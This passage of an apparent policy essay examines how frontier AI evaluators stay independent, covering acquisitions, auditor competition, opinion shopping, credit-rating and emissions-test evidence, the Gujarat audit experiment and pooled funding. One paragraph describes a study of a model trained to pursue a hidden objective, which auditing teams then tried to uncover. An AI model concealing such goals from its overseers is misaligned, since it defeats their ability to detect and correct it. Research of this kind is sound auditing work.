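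Goodfire is not entirely neutral even now. Anthropic invested $1 million in it in 2025, so OpenAI's closest rival owns part of one of OpenAI's assessors. Menlo Ventures and Lightspeed, which joined Goodfire's February funding round, also invest in Anthropic. Anthropic's stake is tiny and probably affects nothing. But Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and that rule would not cover a developer that owns part of an evaluator examining another company.

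If a developer bought an evaluator, both the buyer and its rivals would lose a possible independent evaluator. In the earlier example, if one of the three developers bought one of the four evaluators that may serve several developers, the other two would be unlikely to let a competitor's staff into their laboratories, and the buyer couldn't call its own employees independent. Each developer would then have three candidates instead of four, and three possible pairs instead of six. Only the buyer would get something in exchange, a good internal team.

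The buyer's rivals may also lose secrets. An evaluator that has worked inside a laboratory knows how the laboratory's monitoring fails and perhaps how it trains its models. A contract can forbid the evaluator to pass this on, but it is difficult to enforce once the same people are designing systems for the buyer. The 2023 US merger guidelines cover both the risk that a company might cut off a service its rivals depend on and the risk that it might gain access to their sensitive information.

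This happened in the AI industry in June 2025, when Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired its chief executive. Scale mainly prepared training data for developers, but it also ranked models, and the US government had chosen it that February to help with outside testing. Google and OpenAI both moved work away from Scale after the deal. The mere possibility that Meta would misuse its minority stake made Scale much less useful to Meta's competitors.

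Rivals also lose a fair comparison when one developer has a special relationship with a test. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI built, and had access to many of the problems and solutions before announcing in December 2024 that its o3 model had scored 25.2%. No other model had solved more than 2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch AI had agreed not to disclose OpenAI's funding until the announcement. OpenAI had verbally promised not to train on the problems, and Epoch AI kept back a separate set for its own checks. The score may have been honest, but Google and Anthropic could not compete on the same terms.

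A developer can hire a company's team without buying the company. In August 2025 Anthropic hired the founders and most of the staff of Humanloop, a London start-up whose software helped businesses test and improve AI applications. Humanloop closed its service the following month, and its customers had to find another. Regulators who review mergers would easily miss such a deal. Non-profits such as METR and Transluce have no shareholders to buy out, but a developer could hire their teams in the same way.

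Regulators could forbid developers from buying evaluators, but some evaluators would then never get started. Investors fund firms like Goodfire partly because a large company might one day buy them, and a ban would exclude the most likely buyers. A narrower rule would allow the sale but require the evaluator to finish or hand over its work for other developers, delete their confidential data, and keep its staff off related projects at the buyer for a fixed period. Developers can also get this protection without legislation by writing the same terms into their contracts before they give an evaluator access.

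## Does competition among auditors make audits better or worse?

Competition improves audits if customers want the truth, or if someone can catch a careless auditor and put it out of business. If customers mainly want to pass, competition tends to make auditors lenient. Frontier AI developers probably want a report that is both credible and favorable, so the effect of competition depends on whether their auditors compete on credibility or on leniency.

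### The case for a market in regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, want private regulators to compete for AI companies' business. They first proposed this in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Their later paper, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), argues that legislatures can't write technical rules fast enough, and that industry standards bodies have no democratic right to decide how much risk the public should bear.

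Under their proposal, the government would choose an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private regulators, each with its own method of achieving it. Every company would have to hire one of these regulators but could switch. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, but are not supposed to compete on how safe their clients are, because the government would check their results and could suspend or revoke their licences.

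Hadfield and Clark expect this market to attract investors and engineers who would not build testing tools inside a government. The government would supervise perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and each regulator would have a reason to expose rivals that cheated. For frontier models, they imagine licensed firms that attack a model to see whether it would help terrorists make biological weapons. A group of experts would decide whether a firm's work "warrants high confidence" that the model is safe from such misuse.

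*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) borrows much of this but makes it voluntary. A licensed private body would certify developers that met its safety standards and audit them once a year. In return, nobody could sue a certified developer in tort (the law of civil claims for injury and damage) over harm that someone else caused by misusing its model. Reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developers would not get this protection.

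Ball, then a fellow at Fathom, recognised that developers might all choose the most lenient certifier. He proposes that if the government revokes a negligent certifier's licence, all of its clients should lose their legal protection. A developer would therefore avoid a lax certifier, because a disaster at another client could leave the developer without protection too.

According to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Fathom turned Ball's proposal into model legislation. Connecticut has since created a pilot with up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. Fathom also welcomed the FRONTIER Act because it would license competing verifiers instead of writing one testing method into law, and let the government revoke the licence of a verifier whose work failed in practice.

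Ball's collective penalty would work best in an industry with many companies. With half a dozen frontier developers, revoking one certifier's licence might remove the protection of a third of the industry, and a government could hesitate to do that, as prosecutors apparently did with KPMG. The penalty also gives Company A a reason to keep quiet if it learns its certifier has been too easy on Company B. Ball calls the penalty blunt and expects the government to use it only for serious misconduct, so a certifier that was slightly too lenient would probably keep its licence.

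### Quick and cheap verification

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Keller Scholl, who studied the economics of AI for his doctorate at RAND, argues that such a market would fail. He expects verifiers to apply the minimum safety rules the government accepted, then compete for clients on speed and cost. A verifier that did more would be slower and have higher costs than its rivals, and its clients would have little reason to pay for the extra work.

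Scholl doubts the usual reply that a developer's own customers will insist on strict verification. Someone who buys a building wants it to meet a strict fire code, because the buyer loses the building if it burns down. But some companies that buy AI might prefer a lightly checked model with better features, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. The penalties for bad auditors can also be small. The accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of $745,000.

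Hadfield and Clark discuss credit rating agencies and the Boeing 737 MAX as warnings of this danger, but they blame weak oversight more than competition, since the rating agencies were legally protected from liability for their errors and had no formal government supervision. Scholl, Hadfield and Clark all expect verifiers that meet a minimum standard to compete mainly on cost, but Scholl disagrees with the other two about whether a government can enforce that standard.

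The government can probably judge verifiers of self-driving cars by their results, because it can count crashes. It can't do this for AI catastrophes, because a verifier that overlooks a one-in-a-thousand yearly risk of disaster will most likely have a perfect record for decades. The licensing experts would then have to judge the verifier's methods, which is the technical work that Hadfield and Clark hoped to leave to the market.

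One partial solution is to test verifiers on models with known faults. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tried something similar in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find the problem. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could only use the model as an ordinary customer would, failed. A government could rank verifiers by their success in such exercises and remove the worst, although a verifier that finds planted faults may still miss faults that nobody planted.

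Hadfield and Clark admit that the small number of developers is a further problem. If only two or three companies make a type of AI, it is hard to sustain several regulators that each have several clients and fear losing them. Hadfield and Clark suggest limiting market share, making it easier to switch regulators, and licensing regulators in many countries so that they have more potential clients. A global market would help regulators of facial recognition much more than evaluators of frontier models, because there are so few frontier developers anywhere.

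### What a monopoly certifier reveals

A well-known economic argument for competition starts with a monopoly certifier. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, studied a certifier that can discover a product's quality and decides in advance how much to tell buyers. He found that a monopoly does best by revealing only whether the product meets a minimum standard.

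Suppose products vary evenly in value from 0 to 1 and testing costs nothing. Sellers know what their products are worth but buyers don't, so buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth on average. If the certifier publishes exact values, sellers of poor products will not pay for a test. Its most profitable fee is 0.25, which sellers pay if their products are worth more than 0.5, so it earns an average of 0.125 per seller.

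Now suppose the certifier gives the same pass to every product worth more than zero. Products with a pass sell for 0.5, their average value. Buyers assume that a product without a pass is worthless, so almost every seller will pay nearly 0.5 for a pass. The certifier earns about four times as much and tells buyers almost nothing.

A competitor can spoil this by offering exact results to sellers of the best products, who lose most from sharing a label with everyone else. Once they leave, the pass is worth less, and the next-best sellers want to leave too. Lizzeri found that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything. In practice, certifiers do sometimes withhold details. *Coarse Grades* gives the example of Underwriters Laboratory, a product-testing organisation that awards pass-or-fail labels and typically keeps the exact results confidential.

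Lizzeri's assumptions fit frontier AI poorly. His certifier sets terms that sellers can only accept or refuse, whereas the big AI developers largely dictate terms to their evaluators. He also treats product quality as fixed, but a developer can improve its safeguards before an audit. Pollrich and Wagner (2013), in *Opacity and honest certification*, note that if producers can choose their quality, a certifier has to reveal information to give them a reason to invest in it. Finally, Lizzeri assumes that the certifier never lies, though it may disclose little.

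If auditors are honest, competition can make their reports more informative, because a developer with unusually good safeguards wants readers to know how good they are. A law that requires auditors to determine only whether safeguards are "adequate" doesn't encourage this.

### Why honesty may need high fees

*Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) models a certifier that can take a bribe from the seller of a worthless product and certify the product as perfect. Buyers discover the truth after using the product and never trust that certifier again.

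Let f be the certifier's fee and c the cost of a test. Let d be the value that the certifier puts on a dollar of profit in the next period compared with a dollar today, and k the share of a bribe's value that actually reaches it. Products again vary evenly in value from 0 to 1. After some rearrangement, Strausz's condition for honesty is

d/(1 − d) × (1 − 2f)(f − c) ≥ k(1 − f)

The left side is the present value of an honest certifier's expected future profits, given that a share 1 − 2f of sellers will pay the fee. The right side is the value to the certifier of the largest bribe a seller would pay.

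Suppose testing costs nothing and bribes reach the certifier in full. The most profitable fee is then 0.25, and at that fee the certifier stays honest only if it values a dollar in the next period at 86 cents or more. If competition pushes the fee down to 0.10, the threshold rises to 92 cents, so a certifier that values the dollar at between 86 and 92 cents would now cheat. Honesty is easiest at a fee of about 0.29, slightly above the most profitable one, because a higher fee also reduces the largest bribe a seller will pay.

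Dividing the work between certifiers has a similar effect. If two certifiers each charge 0.25 and get half of the future business, each has half as much to lose, and the threshold rises from 86 cents to 92. Strausz concluded that price competition tends to end in monopoly, because a single certifier can stay honest at a fee so low that two competitors charging it would both cheat.

Strausz also suggested that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act might have made auditors less honest, because it reduced the future profits they would lose in a scandal. In the earlier worked example, a ban on consulting had the opposite effect. The results differ because buyers discover a lie 5% of the time in that example and 100% of the time in Strausz's model. Extra business gives the auditor more to lose if a lie is discovered, but it also lets the client threaten to take that business away, and the threat matters more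 when lies are rarely discovered.

Frontier AI is closer to the case in which buyers rarely find out. Someone who uses Claude for a year will learn whether it writes good code, but not whether its safeguards would stop a terrorist, so high fees might not keep an auditor honest.

The small number of developers also matters in Strausz's model, because a producer that sells often can protect its own reputation without a certifier. Under the same assumptions about costs and bribes, his formulas imply that an outside certifier adds nothing when there are only two producers, but that with three or more, the certifier can be trustworthy in some cases where the producers can't. Frontier AI has a few more than three developers, but here too Strausz assumes that buyers eventually learn the truth.

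He argues more broadly that auditors need something valuable to lose. METR charges developers no fees, but it could lose its donors and its influence if it covered up a serious fault. A new commercial evaluator that cuts its price to win a first contract from OpenAI has much less to lose.

### Shopping for a clean report

Developers can shop for an auditor by looking for a lenient one before hiring anyone, or by hiring several and publishing only the most favorable report.

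Suppose a model has a serious fault, and each of three auditors independently has a 0.2 chance of missing it. The chance that all three find it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, so there is about a 0.49 chance that at least one misses it and gives the developer a clean report to publish. If the developer must publish every report, readers will miss the fault only if all three auditors do, and the chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008.

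| Number of auditors | Chance of a clean report if the developer publishes only the best | Chance that all miss the fault if the developer publishes every report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.008 |

The auditors are equally good in both columns, so the difference comes from the publication rule. Readers who don't know which rule applies can badly misjudge the risk. Suppose half of all models have the fault, and auditors never report a fault that isn't there. A clean report from a developer's only auditor leaves a 17% chance that the model is faulty. If the developer secretly chose the most favorable of three reports, the chance is 33%, but a reader who knows of only one report will still think it is 17%.

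The calculation assumes that auditors make independent mistakes, which is optimistic if the developer shows them all the same records. Extra auditors help much less if they all miss a fault for the same reason. Suppose there is a 0.1 chance that the developer withholds the crucial evidence, causing every auditor to miss the fault. Otherwise, each auditor independently misses it one time in nine, so each auditor's total chance of missing it is still 0.2. The chance that three auditors all miss it is then about 0.10, more than twelve times what it would be if their mistakes were fully independent.

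*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) models shopping for credit ratings, which are opinions on how likely a borrower is to repay. The company or bank that issues the debt sees each agency's proposed rating before deciding whether to buy and publish it, and some investors take published ratings at face value. In the model, two agencies serve investors worse than one if the agencies follow the same rating policy in both cases, because the issuer has more chances to find a rating that will impress trusting investors.

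In their model, agencies also inflate ratings more when more investors are trusting or when a damaged reputation costs less. This inflation is worse in booms, which is discouraging for an industry growing as fast as AI. They recommend that issuers pay before they see the rating and publish every rating an agency produces.

This model's assumptions fit AI auditing better than Lizzeri's do. Developers can commission several evaluations, many readers can't judge a technical report, and the White House accord doesn't require signatories to publish anything. But there are currently too few evaluators for developers to shop around much. Replacing METR with an unknown firm would also attract attention, which gives the public some protection. A developer could more easily shop around for a biology test, because few outsiders would notice a change of evaluator.

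A rule on publication also has to cover preliminary work. Otherwise a developer could ask three firms for an informal opinion and commission a formal audit only from the most favourable one. Developers could register each evaluation before it begins, as researchers register clinical trials, so that outsiders would notice a missing report. US-listed companies already have to disclose recent disagreements with an auditor they replace, and the old auditor must state publicly whether it agrees with the company's account.

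Shopping of this kind seems to work in financial audit. Clive Lennox's *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?* (2000) estimates that British listed companies would have received unfavourable reports more often if they had made the opposite decision about whether to change auditors. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but the estimate suggests that companies were choosing their auditors partly for leniency.

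### Paying auditors for the faults they find

*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) shows how paying auditors for each fault they find can fail to reward strict auditors. In its model, a good auditor detects unsafe behaviour 60% of the time and a poor one never does. Thorough testing is expensive, so the good auditor earns one unit less than the poor one. The government can't tell the two apart, but AI companies can. In the cases that matter most, the companies behave safely when they face a good auditor and take risks when they face a poor one.

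If the government pays auditors a bounty for catching unsafe companies, a good auditor deters its clients from taking risks, so it finds nothing and earns no bounty, even though it has paid for expensive tests. Auditors learn that poor work is more profitable, and the companies go back to taking risks.

Bova et al. suggest paying every auditor a fixed sum and taking it back if the auditor is later found to have missed unsafe behaviour. In their example, good work costs an auditor one unit more than poor work. With a payment of 1.2 units, a good auditor whose clients behave safely finishes 0.2 units ahead. A poor auditor's clients take risks, so it loses the payment and finishes with nothing. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of good work.

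The result also matters where nobody pays a bounty. Evaluators become famous by finding alarming faults, and an evaluator that spends months inside a well-run company and finds little may struggle to raise money. Bova et al. warn that a reputation system can act as a hidden bounty in this way. Donors and governments could avoid the problem by judging evaluators on how thoroughly they searched.

But someone has to find the faults that auditors miss, so the government still needs good monitoring of its own. The model also assumes 50 AI companies and 50 auditors. Reducing the number of auditors to about ten makes no difference, but reducing the number of AI companies to about ten weakens the benefit, and there are fewer frontier AI companies than that. Bova et al. also don't model how auditors compete for clients. They explain how to reward effort, but not how to stop a developer from choosing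 the auditor who makes the least effort.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating provides some of the best evidence on competition. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the business for decades and were paid mostly by the issuers whose debt they rated. A third agency, Fitch, then grew through mergers and increased its share of corporate bond ratings from about one in ten in 1997 to about one in three a decade later.

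Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn used this growth as a natural experiment in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011). Fitch expanded faster in some industries than in others, so they could compare how Moody's and S&P rated companies in each industry between 1995 and 2006. Where Fitch had a larger share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, though only by a fraction of one step on the rating scale. Their ratings were also less closely correlated with the interest rates investors demanded and worse at predicting which companies would default.

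This fits Strausz's theory, since an agency that expects less future profit has less reason to protect its reputation. But Fitch did not choose its industries at random, and it may have grown fastest where ratings were rising anyway. In 2015, Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang re-examined the evidence and found that the link between Fitch's share and higher ratings disappeared once they allowed for unobserved differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn's result is therefore suggestive but not conclusive.

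The failure of mortgage ratings was much larger. Moody's gave its top rating, AAA, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007, according to the official inquiry into the financial crisis. Of those it rated AAA in 2006, 83% were later downgraded.

This market also had few buyers of ratings, which makes it more relevant to AI than the market for corporate bonds. Thousands of companies issue bonds, and most provide little of an agency's income. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission examined ratings of securities backed by risky home loans, it found that 12 banks had arranged 80% of the deals. An agency that offended one of these banks could lose a lot of business. In October 2007 Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, told his board that in some sectors the market "actually penalizes quality".

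Competition wasn't the only cause, since the agencies also relied on models that underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide, and a monopoly might have made the same mistake. Researchers also disagree about how competition caused harm. In *The Credit Rating Crisis* (2010), Efraim Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz found that securities rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded, as one would expect if issuers had shopped for the best rating and hidden the others.

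*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) found a different pattern in collateralised debt obligations, which bundle other debts together. AAA securities rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. Each agency raised its ratings above its own model's results when its competitor used more generous assumptions. In the worked example, publishing every report reduced the chance of missing a fault from 0.2 to 0.008, but only because the auditors worked independently. If auditors copy each other's leniency to keep clients, readers learn very little even from seeing every report.

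### Vehicle emissions tests

In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet pollution limits. Drivers choose the garage and usually want to pass, while other people breathe the exhaust. Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel studied about 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 garages in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013).

Garages with more competitors nearby passed considerably more cars. They were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed, which helps explain their leniency. Similarly, Thomas Hubbard reported in 2002 that drivers in California were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it.

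Bennett and colleagues did not assign competitors to garages at random, and areas with many garages may differ in ways they could not measure. But their result seems more convincing than the finding about Fitch, because they had far more observations than any study of auditors and could see customers leaving.

They expected the problem to be worst where rules restrict what garages may charge. A garage that can't offer a lower price has to attract customers another way, and leniency costs it almost nothing. Non-profit AI evaluators that charge no fee can't compete on price either. Developers choose among them on skill, reputation and convenience, and an evaluator is more convenient if it asks for fewer records.

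### When a new rating agency was stricter

Competition had a better effect on the ratings of insurance companies. A.M. Best had long been the only major agency to rate how likely insurers were to pay claims. S&P then entered the market, and Neil Doherty, Anastasia Kartasheva and Richard Phillips studied the results in *Information Effect of Entry into Credit Ratings Market* (2012).

They found that an insurer needed to be financially stronger to get a given grade from S&P than to get the equivalent grade from A.M. Best. The insurers that sought a second rating were also stronger than average for their A.M. Best grade. Each A.M. Best grade covered insurers of varying strength, and the stronger ones were willing to pay S&P to show that they were stronger. This closely resembles Lizzeri's theory, in which competition replaces a vague certificate with more informative ones.

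Issuers and insurers could both choose and pay their rating agencies, so that arrangement alone can't explain why competition helped in insurance ratings and probably did harm in mortgage ratings. A second insurance rating was valuable only if it told readers something new. An easy A from S&P would have been useless to an insurer that already had one from A.M. Best. A driver, in contrast, needs only one inspection pass, and a pass from a careless garage is as good as any other. Mortgage ratings had a similar problem, since many investors were subject to rules that required high ratings with little regard for how strict the agency had been.

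Insurer ratings and emissions tests also differ in who can act on them. People who buy insurance lose money if the insurer fails, and the brokers who advise them routinely compare ratings. The people who breathe the exhaust don't choose which garage drivers use. S&P also had a valuable reputation in the bond market that careless insurer ratings could have damaged, while a new garage has no such reputation.

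Outsiders can also change the effect of competition by publishing unsolicited ratings. Wang and Xu (2015) modelled agencies that earn a fee only if the issuer publishes their rating. More competition made the ratings less accurate, unless agencies could also publish unsolicited ones. Competition then made ratings more accurate, because an issuer could no longer suppress an unfavourable opinion by refusing to buy it. METR has published unsolicited evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. It can't do the same for an unreleased OpenAI model or for Anthropic's internal records.

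The compliance audits that Illinois will require look worryingly similar to emissions tests, because a lenient auditor's report will satisfy the law as long as the auditor is competent and financially independent. Competition for this work could easily reward leniency unless someone checks the auditors.

Some voluntary evaluations are more like a second insurance rating. Anthropic already publishes its own risk reports, so a review by METR adds credibility only if readers believe that METR is strict. A developer with good safeguards can therefore gain from hiring a strict evaluator, and evaluators can compete on strictness. But this works only if customers, insurers or investors can tell strict evaluators from lenient ones, and very few can yet.

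## What changes when someone else picks and pays the auditor?

A developer that pays for its own audit normally decides both who audits it and how much the auditor earns. A reform can take away either decision. Changing only who pays achieves little, because an auditor paid by a charity, for example, still needs the developer to pick it again. Having someone else choose the auditor achieves more, even if the developer still pays, but the developer can then push down the fee or offer the auditor other business.

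In the earlier worked example, reporting a serious fault cost the auditor $4 million on average, and staying silent cost $2 million. If a fund pays the same fees but the developer still chooses the auditor, neither figure changes. If an independent body chooses the auditor, and the chance of losing the work falls from 50% to 5%, reporting the fault costs only $400,000 on average.

| | Developer pays | Someone else pays |
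|---|---|---|
| **Developer chooses** | Accenture's evaluation of Anthropic | METR's work at Anthropic, which donors fund |
| **Someone else chooses** | A 2010 US plan for credit ratings | The Gujarat pollution experiment, most plans for a pooled AI fund |

Anthropic pays Accenture directly because the work is urgent, but says that in the long term the money "should come from pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic explained in October that its published criteria also exclude evaluators that depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, as OpenAI does, and experts see this as a threat to the evaluators' independence, Reuters reports.

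### Credit ratings and stock research

After the financial crisis, two US senators, Al Franken and Roger Wicker, tried to stop banks from choosing who rated their mortgage securities. They proposed a board, made up mostly of investors, that would choose which agency gave each new security its first rating. The bank would still pay, and could buy further ratings from any agency. The Senate passed the amendment by 64 votes to 35 in May 2010, but the negotiators who merged the Senate and House bills replaced it with an order to study the idea. The Securities and Exchange Commission published its study in December 2012 and never set up the board.

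Opponents argued that investors would mistake an assigned rating for one with government approval, and that an agency with guaranteed work would have little reason to do it well. The second objection is serious because a lottery gives a careless agency as much work as a careful one, so whoever runs it also has to measure accuracy and drop the worst performers. The board could have considered past accuracy, but it takes years to find out which agencies correctly rated securities that rarely default. It would take even longer to find out which AI auditors correctly judged the risk of a catastrophe.

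Another American reform did go ahead in 2003, when ten investment banks paid about $1.4 billion to settle charges over their stock research, which some analysts had slanted to win business from the companies they covered. Roughly $430 million of this was for independent research. For five years, each bank had to offer its customers reports from at least three outside research firms, and an independent consultant, not the bank, chose the firms.

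There was some reason to expect better advice from independent firms. Brad Barber, Reuven Lehavy and Brett Trueman later compared recommendations from before the settlement, and found that shares the independent firms rated "buy" had outperformed those the banks rated "buy" by almost eight percentage points a year. But the banks' "hold" and "sell" recommendations did better, so independence didn't guarantee quality. Few customers seem to have read the free reports, and most banks stopped buying them when the obligation ended in 2009. Research firms that had relied on this money had to find other customers or shrink. AI evaluators could face the same problem if developers agreed to fund them for only a few years.

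Investors can also choose and pay a rating agency themselves. Han Xia studied one that works this way, Egan-Jones, in *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?* (2014). After Egan-Jones began to cover a company, the ratings that the company bought from Standard & Poor's followed its credit risk more closely. Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, so something else about those companies may explain part of the improvement. The most likely explanation is still that Standard & Poor's took more care once investors could compare its ratings with another agency's.

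This is encouraging for AI because it suggests developers could keep paying some evaluators as long as someone else paid for at least one competent rival. But Egan-Jones could work from published accounts, which an evaluator of unreleased models can't do. Investor-paid ratings are also hard to sustain because subscribers can share them with people who haven't paid. This is partly why the big agencies switched to charging issuers in the 1970s.

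### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when someone other than the audited firm picks and pays the auditor comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year to measure their waste water and boiler smoke. The rules included several safeguards that people now propose for AI. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate. The system still worked badly. Plants reported paying about 24,000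 rupees, or $480, for an audit that would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system randomly assigned each plant an auditor, which the plant had to use. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the readings by measuring the same pollutants at the same places without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also linked pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and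 the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Back-checks at the plants under the old system showed that auditors had often reported plants as within pollution limits when they were not. The auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in boiler smoke, but the back-checks put the figure at 59%. The auditors had placed 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a plant looks legal without looking suspiciously clean, but only 19% were in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

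The new system cut these false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. But auditors in the new system still placed 39% of plants just below the particulate limit, while the back-checks found only 14% there.

About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the new system than at the others. Most of the drop was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all of the cuts. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator punished large violations far more often than small ones. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten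 times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its power more than 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% when a plant was only slightly over.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost around $1,300 per plant and produced a benefit of $7,300. The experiment lasted only two years, and the back-checkers might have started to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

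Because random assignment, central payment and back-checks all began together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. There is some evidence that the bonuses had an effect, because auditors' pollution readings under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. But every plant in the new system got the bonuses at the same time, so this evidence is weaker than that for the main result. The back-checks may also have had a separate effect, since auditors became more accurate at plants under the old system after a back-check at one of their clients.

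The researchers expected the parts to depend on each other. If plants can still choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, and back-checks alone provide only a weak incentive. Random assignment won't help if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. An auditor that nobody checks can take a higher fee without doing better work.

### Five developers instead of 473 plants

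Random assignment worked in Gujarat partly because there were many plants and between 34 and 42 audit firms. An auditor that offended one plant was unlikely to need its goodwill again. If each of five developers drew two evaluators a year from a list of four, an evaluator would have an even chance of returning to the same developer the next year, so it would still have a reason to stay on good terms with the developer's staff, who can make the next visit easy or difficult.

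An auditor also needs much longer to learn how a frontier developer works than to locate a factory's waste pipe. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where this initial learning takes a long time. A three-year term would suit AI better than an annual draw, provided the developer couldn't end it early.

Back-checks are harder too. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later with the same equipment, but an AI developer may have changed the model by then, and the second evaluator would need much of the first one's access. The developer could be required to keep a copy of the model and its records, so that the second evaluator could repeat a few randomly chosen tests or reread a sample of the same transcripts. Bonuses for accuracy would be harder still. Nobody can measure how far an auditor's judgement that a safeguard is "adequate" differs from the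 truth, and four evaluators are too few to divide sensibly into quarters.

Even so, back-checks may be the most useful part of the package to copy. Suppose someone back-checks 20% of audits and catches a concealed fault half the time. In the worked example, this would raise the chance of discovery from 5% to about 14.5%, even if the developer still chose and paid the auditor. That is above the 10% at which honesty becomes more profitable for the auditor. But discovery has to carry a penalty, and at present no one can take away an AI evaluator's right to practise.

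The plants in Gujarat polluted less because the regulator could cut off their electricity. An honest report on a frontier model has no comparable consequence yet, so the drop in pollution is less likely to carry over to AI than the drop in false reports.

### A fund that developers pay into

The money in Gujarat's pool came from the researchers, so the experiment didn't test whether industry would pay into one. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that AI companies each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the time, this came to between $10 million and $50 million for a top company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. The fund would also set criteria for who qualified, rotate assessors after a fixed period, and give them a protected channel for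 reporting interference.

Koivula and Tlaie would start the fund with money from members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. This is quick, but it gives the companies a lot of influence over the fund's rules and its first managers. A company could also threaten to leave after a bad report. xAI isn't a member of the Forum, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, so it could benefit from public trust in the industry's audits without paying for them.

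Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body with more authority in July 2026. It would resemble FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight. According to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*, industry would provide most of its money, but independent experts would hold a majority on its board. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and passing the body's tests could later become a condition of selling a model in the US. Developers couldn't choose between auditors, because there would be only one body, but they might try to keep its budget small.

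A compulsory levy would prevent companies from refusing to join or threatening to leave. The government would set the rate, and a regulator would assign and pay the evaluators. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) recommends funding both government institutes and outside auditors with a mixture of public money and industry fees.

The levy rate could be very low. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its revenue was $2 billion a month, and Anthropic reported in April that its annualized revenue had passed $30 billion. At those levels, a 0.1% levy on these two companies alone would have raised about $54 million a year, and it would probably raise more now.

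| Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|
| 0.1% levy on OpenAI and Anthropic, at spring 2026 revenues | about $54 million a year |
| METR, total contributions in 2024 | $13.6 million |
| METR, commitments over six months in 2026 | about $71 million, perhaps to spend over several years |
| Britain's AISI | about £66 million a year |
| The US CAISI | about $10 million a year |

If an embedded evaluator costs $500,000 a year, including overheads, two teams of six at each of five developers would cost $30 million, leaving $24 million for computing power and back-checks. Anthropic's planned yearly investment in its project with Accenture is nearly four times what the levy would raise from both companies. Money is therefore not the main obstacle to a fund.

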